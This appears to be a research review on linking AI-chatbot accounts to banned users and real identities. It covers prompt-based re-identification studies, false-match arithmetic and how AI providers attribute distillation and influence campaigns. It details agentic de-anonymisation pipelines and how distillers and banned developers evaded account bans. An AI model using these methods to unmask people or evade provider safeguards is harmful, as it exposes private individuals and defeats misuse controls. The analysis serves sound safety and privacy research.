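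The simulated campaigns were also unrealistically large. They made up 14–50% of the accounts, whereas a campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. At 2.5% of accounts or less, Khilar found no detector that worked well enough to use. But when the provider already knew 30% of a campaign's accounts, the method found 96–100% of all its accounts, although Khilar set the threshold using the test data and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size. For misuse attribution, this suggests using queries to extend a link that payment or network records have already established.

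Such a detector finds a campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. That repetition is good evidence of a common operation, but it doesn't show whether one engineer or a whole department ran it.

No published study appears to have tested whether people can be re-identified from a provider's real API logs. Liu and colleagues used public datasets, and Khilar used a chat log. The nearest substitute is the coding-agent test in PromptAnonBench, where the known users were mostly individual developers. Nixon and colleagues have released a year of API records with anonymised user IDs, so researchers could at least test whether timing and prompt length identify an account after several months. But the records don't include the prompts, and a "user" may be an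 entire app.

### Identifiers for the people behind a key

A developer can solve part of the problem by telling the provider which requests come from the same end user, without naming that user. OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks* describes a field for this called the safety identifier. The developer fills it with a fixed code for each user, such as a hash of an internal account number. OpenAI recommends the field but doesn't require it. Anthropic also leaves the choice to developers, and notes that such codes help it pinpoint violations.

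If an app's traffic repeatedly reaches OpenAI's high-risk thresholds, OpenAI warns the developer and may then cut off the whole organisation's access to the model, usually after seven days. If the developer sends an identifier for each end user, OpenAI can block one user instead. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI companies, says that requests without an identifier all share one identity, so a block triggered by one person can affect everyone on the account. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in programs that use language models, lists leaving out the identifier as one of them.

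Identifiers would also make behavioural matching more feasible, since a provider could profile each end user separately instead of averaging the behaviour of thousands. The provider would still have to remove the app's template, but that is easy when every request under the key contains it.

These codes are much less useful for catching someone who comes back. A blocked user who opens a new account with the app gets a new code, and OpenAI leaves it to the developer to prevent this. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* allows a session number, which may last only for one visit. Someone who moves to another app will usually get a different code too. But if both apps hash the same email address in the same way, the codes will match, and the provider could link the two accounts without studying behaviour.

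The provider also has to trust the developer. A reseller that hides its customers could give them all the same code, or invent a new one for every request. The provider would then have to go back to comparing prompts, each of which would carry a false label.

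## Can a chat log lead to a real name?

Unlike linking, naming a user requires a record that already includes a name, such as a LinkedIn profile, a staff page or a list of publications. A fact that the user disclosed is usually what leads to the name. Habits such as writing in lower case or working at two in the morning rarely help, because staff pages don't record them.

A fact about a user can help identify them even if it appears only once, whereas a habit has to recur. Suppose someone mentions that they teach chemistry in a town of 50,000 adults, and in another conversation asks about their beehives. If one adult in 1,000 teaches chemistry and one in 500 keeps bees, and the two are unrelated, we would expect only about 0.1 other people in the town to fit both descriptions. Neither remark identifies the person by itself, but together they probably do if someone can look up the town's chemistry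 teachers and beekeepers.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, showed that facts can be enough to identify someone without any trace of their writing style. They started with 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for public question-and-answer sessions, and collected facts about them from web pages they had linked to. A language model then turned each person's facts into an invented interview about using AI at work, leaving out names and other direct identifiers. Because the model wrote every answer, the interviews contain none of the person's own style. The best systems tested, which could search the web, named the right person for about 48% of the interviews, although they could suggest several names each time. The scoring would also accept similar spellings, such as "John Stone" for "John Smith", but few wrong guesses are likely to be that close.

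Wen and Li then replaced some facts with false ones in 143 interviews that at least one system had solved. This changed less than 1% of the text, but the average success rate fell from 75.1% to 34.2%.

### Naming people who weren't hiding

Lermen and colleagues tried a similar search on real people's writing. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose public biographies linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed the link, names, usernames and anything else that directly identified them. An agent with web access then tried to identify each user, giving no answer when its confidence was low.

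They did the same with two small groups of Reddit users whose names they could check. One group was academics with their real names in their usernames, and the other was people who had posted their LinkedIn profiles to get CV advice.

| Group | People | Named correctly | Named wrongly | No answer | Share of names that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% |
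| Reddit academics | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% |
| Reddit career advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% |

(The published Hacker News counts leave one person unaccounted for.) Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the people in the Hacker News group are easier to name than most pseudonymous users. Someone who links their account to LinkedIn isn't trying to hide, and may have posted about their job for years on the assumption that readers know who they are. Those posts remain after the link is removed, and the editing also left in employers, universities and the names of colleagues. Everyone in the group also had a LinkedIn profile, so there was always a public page to find. People in the career-advice group had often discussed only general software topics, and the agent named just a quarter of them.

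Lermen and colleagues argue that this bias affects how many people the agent identifies but not how often it guesses wrong, since a well-calibrated agent should give no answer when it can't identify someone. Wen and Li's results count against this. The names their systems labelled as high-confidence were right 90% of the time for professors but only 48% for actors. A professor's employer, field and publications are all online and together usually fit one person, while many actors share the same credits. Nobody knows whether people who misuse AI are more like the professors or the actors in this respect.

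### From a name to an account

Lermen and colleagues also built a program that works in the opposite direction, from a known person to a pseudonymous account. It has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model condenses each person's posts or profile into a short summary of facts.
2. **Search.** The program turns the summaries into embeddings and retrieves the accounts most similar to the known person.
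3. **Reason.** A language model compares these candidates in detail and either picks one or rejects them all.
4. **Calibrate.** The program gives each match a confidence score, so that the researchers can discard the doubtful ones.

The program searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for matches to 987 LinkedIn profiles. With the threshold set so that 99% of matches were right, it found the correct account for 45.1% of people. Without the reasoning stage, it found only 4.4%. An older method that compares lists of attributes, such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%. Embeddings are good at finding people with similar careers, but noticing a mismatched detail, such as a different graduation year, probably takes a closer reading.

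This direction would suit a provider that already suspects a particular person. But every LinkedIn profile in the test had a matching account, whereas a suspect may never have used the service.

People who disclose more are much easier to recognise. In a test on 9,781 Reddit users, the program had to match each person's posts in a general film forum to their posts in more specialised ones, using only the films they discussed and their opinions of them. With 90% of its matches correct, it found 3.1% of the people who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

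Facts about a user can also remain true after a project ends. When Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into two parts at least a year apart, the program matched about a third of the users, and 99% of its matches were right. They had instructed the language model that wrote the summaries to look for lasting facts, such as a person's city or profession.

### The interviews that Anthropic published

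In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which a chatbot asked professionals about their use of AI, with some identifying details removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. A language model picked out 24 that mentioned published work, and an agent searched the web for the publications. Li checked the most confident matches by hand and accepted six. Some of these were theses, which have a single author, so the match names the interviewee. A paper with five authors only narrows the search to five people. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

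Identifying an interviewee links them to everything else they said in the interview. Li points out that some scientists had criticised their colleagues or described uses of AI that their institutions might forbid. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen and colleagues later used an agent to search the same interviews. It named 11 of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied Li's method to all 1,250 interviews and kept 53 in which the evidence pointed to one person or a small group.

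In a stricter check, Wen and Li repeated each search up to four times and accepted a name only if it came up at least three times. They accepted names for 43 interviews, or 3.4%. Their main method had linked 72 interviews to a named person, and 30 of these failed the check. Passing the check doesn't prove that a name is right, since a model can make the same mistake every time, and none of these researchers had a list of the real participants.

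Unlike ordinary chats, the interviews also prompted scientists to disclose details of their work. The chatbot began by asking each of them to describe a recent project from first idea to final result.

### One name from ordinary ChatGPT logs

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tried to name people from their everyday use of ChatGPT. From 1,916 sessions, a language model chose 30 conversations relevant to privacy, leaving out those that were mostly debugging or grammar correction. Ko and colleagues masked names, email addresses and file paths, then gave all 30 conversations together to an agent with web access. The agent combined hints about location, employer, job and research topic with the dates of events mentioned in the chats, and named one person.

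The researchers could check this name because the logs came from their own group, which had at most 12 possible users, and the person was a member. But they had no record of who wrote which conversation, so they could confirm only that the agent had named someone in the group, not that this person wrote the conversations it relied on. The agent may have combined clues from several colleagues, who would share an employer and perhaps a research topic.

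One name from 30 conversations isn't a success rate, because one person may have written several of the conversations. Ko and colleagues say their case studies can't establish how often a chat log leads to a real name. Researchers are also unusually easy to identify, since their publications and careers are online.

The agent did better with search histories that AOL released in 2006. Ko and colleagues chose 40 histories in which the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests kept recurring, and found public evidence to support 10 names from them.

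Many chat histories probably contain some facts of this kind. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from the complete ChatGPT histories of users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues) found private data in only 8% of 100,342 conversations that people had shared through public links, but in 20% of the longest ones. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, partly because *Chatbot Confessions* didn't count some kinds of disclosure, such as religion and political opinions. A provider has the whole history, so it can combine facts from conversations that reveal little by themselves.

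### When style does lead to a name

Writing style alone can reveal a person's real name if they have published a lot under it. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had identified her from unpublished writing, some of it from high school. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), passages of 150 words were enough, but the model could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

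The journalist Megan McArdle, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), found that the model needed 1,441 and 1,132 words of two unpublished pieces of fiction to identify her, but as few as 124 words of a eulogy for her mother. She had removed only the most specific biographical details from the eulogy, so the remaining facts may have helped the model. *claude knows who you are* describes similar results with less famous bloggers, though the model failed to recognise one of them from much shorter passages.

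These informal tests don't measure how often the names are wrong, but they suggest that a blogger who misuses a model could be recognised by their style even if they disclose no facts about themselves. Someone who has never published anything would be much harder to identify, however distinctive their style.

### Would someone misusing a system give themselves away?

A person building ransomware has little reason to mention their town or their job. Most of their prompts will be technical, like the debugging sessions that Ko and colleagues left out. A throwaway account also may not last long enough for small clues to accumulate.

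However, some people who misuse AI disclose a lot. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* describes a user, associated with Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to polish a status report on what seemed to be the same campaign. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes other accounts that had ChatGPT edit their work reports, which revealed some of their security precautions. Work reports can point to an organisation, but they may not reveal which employee typed them.

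*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) explains that, in a US child-abuse investigation, the administrator of several illegal websites told an undercover agent about specific ChatGPT prompts and replies. Investigators then obtained a warrant for OpenAI's records of the matching account, including names, addresses and payment data. The prompts were useful for finding the account, and its records could then supply a name. But according to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, investigators identified the suspect from personal details shared with the agent rather than with ChatGPT, such as having lived in Germany for seven years.

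Facts are also easier to fake than habits. A user can invent a profession, or borrow the details of a real person, who then takes the blame. Wen and Li found that several models flagged contradictions between the false facts and the rest of an interview, but treated them as transcription errors. In that test, doing so helped the models reach the right name. If someone had planted most of the facts, ignoring the contradictions could make a model more confident in the wrong name.

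### What a confident wrong name would cost

If a provider links an account to the wrong banned user, the account holder will at least notice when the account stops working. If investigators match a chat log to the wrong name, the person named may never have used the service. They may not find out until the police or their employer contact them, and they have no log of their own to compare with the one used against them. Investigators may also stop looking for the person who really wrote the prompts.

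A model's stated confidence is a poor safeguard unless someone has tested that model under the same conditions. In Wen and Li's study, one model was right 44% of the time when it labelled its confidence in a name "high", and 97% of the time when it labelled it "very high". Another model's "very high" names were right 99% of the time with web search, but 55% without it. When a search had found the right person but the model chose someone else, it usually gave a specific wrong name instead of a vague description.

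Some errors also follow a pattern, so repeating the search won't remove them. Zaman and Garimella had a language model guess users' country, gender and age after removing messages in which users stated these directly. The model mistook half of the women for men, placed about half of the Pakistani users in other countries, often the US or Britain, and recognised none of the users aged 45 or over as being that old. If a search for a Pakistani woman assumes she is an American man, it will rule her out, and any name it produces will belong to someone else who better fits that assumption.

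A provider could reduce the risk of naming the wrong person by treating a name inferred from chat logs as a lead and checking it against evidence that the search didn't use. A payment card in the same name would be strong support if the card wasn't stolen. A second model reaching the same name from the same chats would add much less, because both models may have relied on the same misleading clue.

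## How many matches would be wrong across a whole service?

Most new accounts with an AI company don't belong to returning banned users, so even a matching program that rarely mistakes a stranger for a banned user can produce more false matches than true ones. How many more depends on the base rate, which here is the share of new accounts that belong to banned users.

Suppose a provider has banned 830 users, about as many as Patel and colleagues had in their gallery. People then open a million new accounts, and 500 of these belong to banned users, a base rate of 1 in 2,000. The provider compares one prompt from each new account with the logs of all 830 banned users. With the rates that Patel and colleagues measured for TF-IDF, this would happen:

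| Threshold | Returning users flagged | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR 1%, TAR 16.6% | 83 | 9,995 | 0.8% |
| FAR 0.1%, TAR 3.4% | 17 | about 1,000 | 1.7% |
| FAR 0.01%, TAR 2.3% | about 12 | about 100 | 10% |

Recognising more of the returning users would hardly help at the first threshold. Even if the program caught all 500, it would still flag the same 9,995 strangers, so fewer than 5% of its flags would be right. A stricter threshold removes most of the strangers, but the provider then misses nearly all the people it is looking for.

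The bottom row is the most uncertain. Patel and colleagues had too few strangers to measure an error rate of 0.01% properly, and the TAR varied by about 1.6 percentage points between rounds of their test, so the program might catch from 4 to 20 people. The base rate is also an assumption. If 50 rather than 500 of the million accounts belonged to banned users, about 1% of the flags in the bottom row would be right.

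A large provider may also have banned far more than 830 people, which would raise the FAR at any given threshold. At the 10% FAR that Pham and colleagues use for their main results, checking a million new accounts would produce about 100,000 false accusations.

### A search in which Google checked the answers

Researchers rarely find out how many of their matches are wrong in a search this large. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It studied anonymised Google search logs that EU law requires Alphabet, Google's parent company, to share with competitors. Six researchers built profiles of 98,501 real people from public sources, such as conference programmes, and used a language model to look for searches that fitted each profile. For instance, a conference speaker travelling abroad might log in to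 their university's website. Google then checked the proposed matches against the names on the accounts.

Of 1,972 proposed matches, 93 were right, 1,118 were wrong and 761 were unclear, often because the person had not been signed in. Excluding the matches that Google could not check at all, 5.7% were right. When a researcher reviewed the model's suggestions before submitting them, 11.3% were right, compared with 5.2% without a review. The review may have helped, but the two groups had different targets.

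The test shows how misleading unchecked matches can be. If d'Entremont and colleagues had counted every unclear match as right, their success rate would have been 43%. These figures don't predict how well a provider could match chat logs, because the researchers were looking for facts about named people and each search session contained at most three records.

### Can a program be strict enough?

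Lermen and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about rare matches. They use this formula for the share of a program's matches that are right:

share right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

π is the base rate. TPR is the share of returning users whom the program matches to the right account, and FMR is the share whom it matches to someone else's. FPIR is the same as the FAR in the table above. When π is very small, nearly all the errors come from the last term. In the example above, matching another 83 returning users to the wrong accounts would barely change the result, because the program has already flagged 9,995 strangers.

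Lermen and colleagues applied the formula to their test on Reddit histories. They report that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their program could find at least 9% of those people with 90% of its matches right. The test was too small to establish this. To be right 90% of the time at that base rate, the program could wrongly match only about one newcomer in a million, and they tested it on only 5,000. A single wrong match among those 5,000 would have put the figure below 90%, so the program must have made none at that threshold.

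With no errors in 5,000 tries, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%. At that rate, among a million people of whom 100 had a match, the program would make 9 right matches and about 600 wrong ones. Still, some people are so recognisable that the program can find them at a threshold that none of the 5,000 strangers passed. However, it had hundreds of comments from each person rather than a single prompt.

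### The trouble with balanced tests

An error rate can also look better than it is when a test contains as many genuine matches as false ones. In *A Large-scale Empirical Analysis of Browser Fingerprints Properties for Web Authentication*, Andriamilanto, Allard and colleagues (2020) tested whether a website could recognise a browser by its technical settings, known as its fingerprint. Of the 262 settings they compared, two fingerprints from the same browser agreed on about 249 on average, and two from different browsers on about 127. When the researchers required at least 232 settings to agree, they wrongly rejected 0.61% of same-browser pairs and wrongly accepted 0.61% of different-browser pairs.

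The test used equal numbers of same-browser and different-browser pairs. With 10,000 of each, the program would accept 9,939 genuine pairs and 61 false ones, so more than 99% of its matches would be right. Crichton and colleagues point out that a tracker would face a very different mix. Among 25,000 browsers, there are about 312 million possible pairs of different browsers. The program would wrongly accept 0.61% of them, producing 1.9 million false matches against fewer than 25,000 true ones. This gives their ratio of 78 false matches to every true one, so only 1.3% of matches would be right.

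The 0.61% is a valid error rate per comparison, because balancing the pairs doesn't change that rate. It also suits the use Andriamilanto and colleagues intended, an extra check at login, where the website makes only one comparison and an impostor still needs the password. It is misleading only when somebody uses it to predict the result of a search.

### Narrowing the search first

The provider can raise the base rate by using other evidence to choose which accounts to compare. Suppose payment and device records narrow the million accounts to 5,000, and 250 of these belong to banned users. At the 1% FAR, the program flags about 42 returning users and 48 strangers, so about 47% of its flags are right, compared with 0.8% before. However, the narrower search leaves out the other 250 returning users.

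Crichton and colleagues used browsing habits to narrow the search for a browser fingerprint. The best shortlist had up to 53 people when the tracker had recorded little browsing, and 13 once it had recorded more.

The provider can also compare against fewer banned users. If other evidence narrows the 830 to ten, the chance of a false match at the same threshold falls from 1% to about 0.012%, assuming the comparisons are independent.

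But the people left after narrowing the search may be more alike than the population the program was tested on. Andriamilanto and colleagues note that a university's standardised browsers are hard to tell apart. In their data, 84% of desktop fingerprints belonged to a single browser, but only 42% of mobile ones did. A search limited to phones would therefore have a higher error rate than the overall one.

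Prompts could have the same problem. If the provider narrows its search to people asking about ransomware, those people will share much of their vocabulary, whereas the strangers in PromptPrint could be asking about anything. If the FAR in this group were 5% instead of 1%, the program would flag about 238 strangers along with the 42 returning users, and the share of flags that are correct would drop from 47% to 15%. The provider would also be counting the same evidence twice, since the subject that put an account on the shortlist would then help it match a banned user. Payment or device records are safer for narrowing the search because they depend less on what people write.

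### Combining several pieces of evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a match. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the account belongs to a banned user, divided by the chance of seeing it if the account belongs to a stranger. For one matching prompt at the first threshold, it is 16.6% divided by 1%, or 16.6. Before the comparison, the odds that a new account belongs to a banned user are 1 to 1,999. Multiplying these odds by 16.6 gives about 1 to 120, which is the same 0.8% probability calculated earlier.

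The narrowing in the last example was much stronger evidence than the prompt. Its likelihood ratio was about 105, because half of the returning users passed it but fewer than 0.5% of the strangers did.

If two pieces of evidence are independent, the provider can multiply their likelihood ratios. Two matching prompts would then have a combined ratio of about 275, and about 12% of the accounts with two matches would belong to banned users. If the provider had 20 prompts from each account and flagged only accounts with at least five matches, it would catch about 114 of the 500 returning users and flag one or two strangers.

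This is much too optimistic, because prompts from the same account are not independent. If a stranger's first prompt matches a banned user because both are building the same kind of malware, the stranger's next prompt will probably match too. Suppose that after one match, the next prompt also matches for 50% of returning users and 30% of strangers. The second prompt has a likelihood ratio of only 1.7, so the combined ratio is about 28 instead of 275. Only about 1.4% of accounts with two matches would belong to banned users.

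The browsing data contain a sign of this effect. Crichton and colleagues gained a lot by adding a second day of browsing but little after the tenth, presumably because later days mostly repeated what the program already had. A provider would learn more from prompts on different subjects, or from a different kind of evidence, such as working hours. Even these can overlap, since people in the same country tend to share a time zone and a language. Measuring the error rate on whole accounts would be safer than multiplying figures for single prompts.

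### How many wrong matches are acceptable?

An investigator who uses the scores only to decide which accounts to read first can tolerate many errors, because a wrong match mostly wastes time. At ten minutes per case, the investigator would spend about 20 hours for each returning user found at the first threshold in the example, and about an hour and a half at the strictest. The errors would still do some harm, because the investigator would read some innocent people's conversations.

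For other uses, the provider has to weigh the harm of a wrong match against the benefit of a right one. If wrongly banning one person does ten times as much harm as catching one returning user does good, a ban is justified only when more than ten in eleven such matches are right. The weights below are only examples, and the last column assumes the original base rate of 1 in 2,000.

| Action | Harm of a wrong match, relative to the benefit of a right one | Share that must be right | Likelihood ratio needed |
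|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for more proof | One tenth | 9% | 200 |
| Banning the account | 10 times | 91% | 20,000 |
| Reporting the user to the police | 1,000 times | 99.9% | 2 million |

At PromptPrint's strictest threshold, one matching prompt has a likelihood ratio of 230. If the 0.01% FAR were reliable, that ratio would be just high enough to justify asking for more proof. It is far too low for a ban, even though a wrongly banned user may be able to appeal. On the shortlist of 5,000 accounts, a ban would need a ratio of only 190, but the provider would have to measure the FAR again within that group.

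The weights also depend on what the banned user did. Missing someone who was planning an attack is far worse than missing a spammer, so weaker evidence might reasonably be enough for a provider to ask for more proof. Reporting someone to the police on weaker evidence is riskier, because a grave accusation also does more harm to an innocent person. A provider that does report a behavioural match should tell the police how many strangers it would expect to match as well. Otherwise the police may take "matched at a 1% false acceptance rate" to mean that the suspect is 99% certain to be the right person.

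### Why a provider may not know its own error rate

To measure these rates, a provider needs two sets of accounts. One is a large set of accounts that don't belong to any banned user and that resemble the accounts it will search. If the program makes no errors on 30,000 such accounts, the provider can be fairly confident that the FAR is below 0.01%. A big service has enough long-standing customers for this. New accounts would be a more realistic test, but some of them belong to banned users nobody has caught. If the program correctly matched 400 of these among a million new accounts, the provider would count them as errors and overestimate the FAR by 0.04 percentage points.

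The other set, pairs of accounts known to belong to the same banned user, is harder to get because people who evade bans rarely admit it. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) built such a set for Wikipedia, which has no list of evaders. They started with groups of accounts that moderators had traced to one person, and looked in each group for an account opened after an earlier one was banned. This gave them 8,551 pairs, but moderators had banned the second account in every pair too, so the set leaves out anyone who escaped notice or came back and behaved well.

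The evaders missing from the test data may be the hardest to recognise. According to Reddit figures cited by Niverthi and colleagues, moderators there identify only about 10% of evaders. Suppose a program recognises 80% of the evaders whom moderators catch, but only 20% of the rest. A test on known evaders would give a TAR of 80%, but the TAR across all evaders would be 26%. The test is also partly circular if moderators caught people because their new accounts resembled their old ones.

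Lermen and colleagues avoided the shortage of known pairs by splitting each person's history in two. A provider could do the same with ordinary accounts, but their owners aren't trying to hide and haven't just learned from a ban what to avoid. Pairs of accounts that share a verified phone number have the same drawback.

A provider could also estimate how many of its matches are right by checking flagged accounts against payment records or asking their users for more proof. To estimate how many returning users it missed, it would need to check a random sample of unflagged accounts too. With 500 returning users in a million accounts, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about five. Some of the people it asks for proof will leave, and the provider will never know whether they were banned users or strangers who didn't want to send a document.

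## How do AI companies link accounts to misuse now?

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish cases in which they linked several accounts to one operation and banned them together. Neither company fully explains its methods, but these cases are the best public evidence of how account linking works. The kinds of personal habits that researchers measure play a small part. Investigators rely more on network and payment records, what users reveal about their work, and chatbot text that later appears in public.

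Companies often grade their confidence in an attribution, and one case can need several grades. In September 2026, Anthropic described a China-based operation that used Claude to monitor dissidents. Anthropic had linked two groups of accounts through shared infrastructure and had high confidence that they belonged to the same actor. It had only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor working for government clients.

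The table compares seven cases. The first comes from Anthropic's February 2026 announcement about distillation (training one model on another's answers), and the next three come from its September report. The last three come from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (all 2026).

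| Case | Accounts | Evidence described | Who it points to, and how firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation of Claude | About 24,000 | Network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure, payment, timing, partners' reports | Three AI companies, "high confidence" |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | 29 | A custom script and its fixed output format | One unnamed operator, stated as fact |
| Surveillance tools in Iran | 16 | Work on the same government case system | Two units tied to security agencies, "high confidence" |
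| Drone software in Russia | 9 | Project content; what linked the accounts is not stated | A small freelance team, "we assess" |
| Posts about US technology policy | Not given | Language, terminology, uploaded work reports | Two groups in China, "likely" |
| Scams in Cambodia | Not given | A lead from WhatsApp, content of conversations | A network in Cambodia, "very likely" |
| Promotion of a supposed think tank | Not given | Language, matching public posts | A group in Russia, "very likely" |

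Because OpenAI gives no account numbers for its three cases, readers can't tell whether a "cluster" contains 3 accounts or 300.

Outside tips started several of these investigations. OpenAI found the Cambodian network through a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that had independently confirmed who was involved. A tip also eases the base-rate problem by narrowing the search.

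### Networks that copy a model

The largest account networks in these reports belong to distillation campaigns. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times.

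Behaviour helped to show that these accounts worked together, but other records did more to show who ran them. Anthropic used request metadata, the technical information that comes with a prompt, to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and to match the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It published no names and doesn't say what the metadata contained, but it was presumably something like a name or username, since public profiles don't record how people write prompts.

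To link a campaign to MiniMax, Anthropic compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, the campaign redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The switch alone is weak evidence, because many ordinary customers also try a new model on its first day.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, reported the accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI also told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. This gives Anthropic's claim about DeepSeek some support, though OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with DeepSeek.

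By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. The largest, by Alibaba, reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Xiaomi's campaign averaged about 13 a day per account, which an ordinary user could easily match. Such an account may stand out only when the provider compares it with others.

Alibaba's program put the same instruction into every request, so an ordinary text search could have found those requests. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool. Searching for the instruction would have made this move easy to follow, although Anthropic doesn't say it did this. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the instruction could be used to identify Alibaba's requests, but attributing whole accounts to Alibaba would have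 blamed it for its rivals' traffic too.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives an early estimate that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by about 90–99%. The estimate depends on Anthropic's ability to recognise distillers. If a campaign moved 90% of its collection to accounts that Anthropic had not recognised, collection through the known accounts would fall by 90% while the campaign's total stayed the same.

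### What users reveal about themselves

In influence operations, which spread propaganda while hiding who is behind it, the best evidence often comes from what users typed. Anthropic linked three accounts to Iranian state propaganda institutions after the users repeatedly named their locations, employers and roles. Some documents they produced had an institution's branding in the footer. Anthropic then used public sources and account records to connect one of the operations to a director-level official.

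In another case, Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese hacking group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, one of whom was applying for a job at a security company. Anthropic did not publish their names, but such a specific description suggests it may know them.

Attribution is less specific when the clues are weaker. Users in two clusters in OpenAI's June report wrote in Simplified Chinese. Those in one cluster also uploaded a report on their strategy. OpenAI concluded that they were likely a social media team at a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. Those in the other cluster used terms common in China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to. Such terms may reveal a user's occupation, but many thousands of people share that occupation.

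Working hours are a similarly broad clue. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes accounts that wrote in Chinese and were mostly active during mainland Chinese business hours. Those hours make a user in California less likely, but they don't distinguish mainland China from Taiwan, Hong Kong or Singapore, which share its time zone.

### Finding the chatbot's text in public

A provider also has evidence that the chat studies lacked, because it keeps the text its model wrote and can look for the same text elsewhere. Anthropic found a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that matched Claude's output exactly. The post was one of several matches in a case involving four accounts, one of which belonged to a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova.

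OpenAI's August case began with AI-generated posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank. The investigation led to ChatGPT users who wrote in Russian and asked the model to remove signs of Russian from their English. OpenAI could not determine how these users were connected to a few real people in Israel who may also have represented the institute.

An exact match on a long passage leaves little doubt about where the text went. It is weaker evidence of who wrote the prompt, because agencies write for clients and people copy each other's posts. Shared images have the same weakness. In its June report, OpenAI noted that an X account had posted images previously shared by another Chinese operation, but did not think this was enough to connect the two.

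### A case that relied mostly on behaviour

Anthropic linked one network to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, although the network's users shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. They used the same AI agent platform and followed the same playbook in every workspace. Most of their output changed the protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" to the group's version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". At least four of the users worked for media outlets belonging to the group's political wing.

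These habits belong to an organisation, so two employees' accounts might resemble each other as closely as two accounts held by one employee. Anthropic said it could not verify how centrally the group controlled the work.

Behaviour is becoming a less reliable guide to who is responsible for a cyberattack. Anthropic reports that skill no longer separates state hackers from criminals or lone activists, because an AI system can now do much of the work for any of them. Yet in the same report, Anthropic grouped suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, by their approaches and objectives, even though their tools and workflows seemed to differ. If many criminals now steal data in much the same way, that similarity is weak evidence of affiliation. Anthropic may have had other evidence that it did not publish.

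### Why a lone returning user is harder to find

Most published cases involve organised operations. Their accounts tend to resemble each other more than a lone user's new account resembles the old one, because they often use the same templates for the same task in the same week. They may also share a payment method. A lone user who returns after a ban has only one active account, so synchronised timing can't reveal them.

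An operation also gives investigators more chances to find a link. The 29 accounts in Bangladesh form 406 possible pairs, while one banned account and one new account form only one. Investigators can also connect two accounts that look different if both resemble a third, which isn't possible when there are only two accounts.

The Bangladeshi operator's script also made unusually regular requests, asking each time for 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic expected the operator to open new accounts and built detectors around what it calls the operation's "behavioral signatures". If these signatures describe the script, the detectors should recognise it on any account, but they would probably miss an operator who came back and typed ordinary questions by hand.

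AI companies have caught some groups that came back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian influence operation that had returned. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the developers of a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries it doesn't serve. The developers regained access within days, and Anthropic later recognised their activity. Anthropic doesn't say how, but the developers were still building the same platform, and one user was still researching the same virus. Recognising them would have been much harder if they had changed projects.

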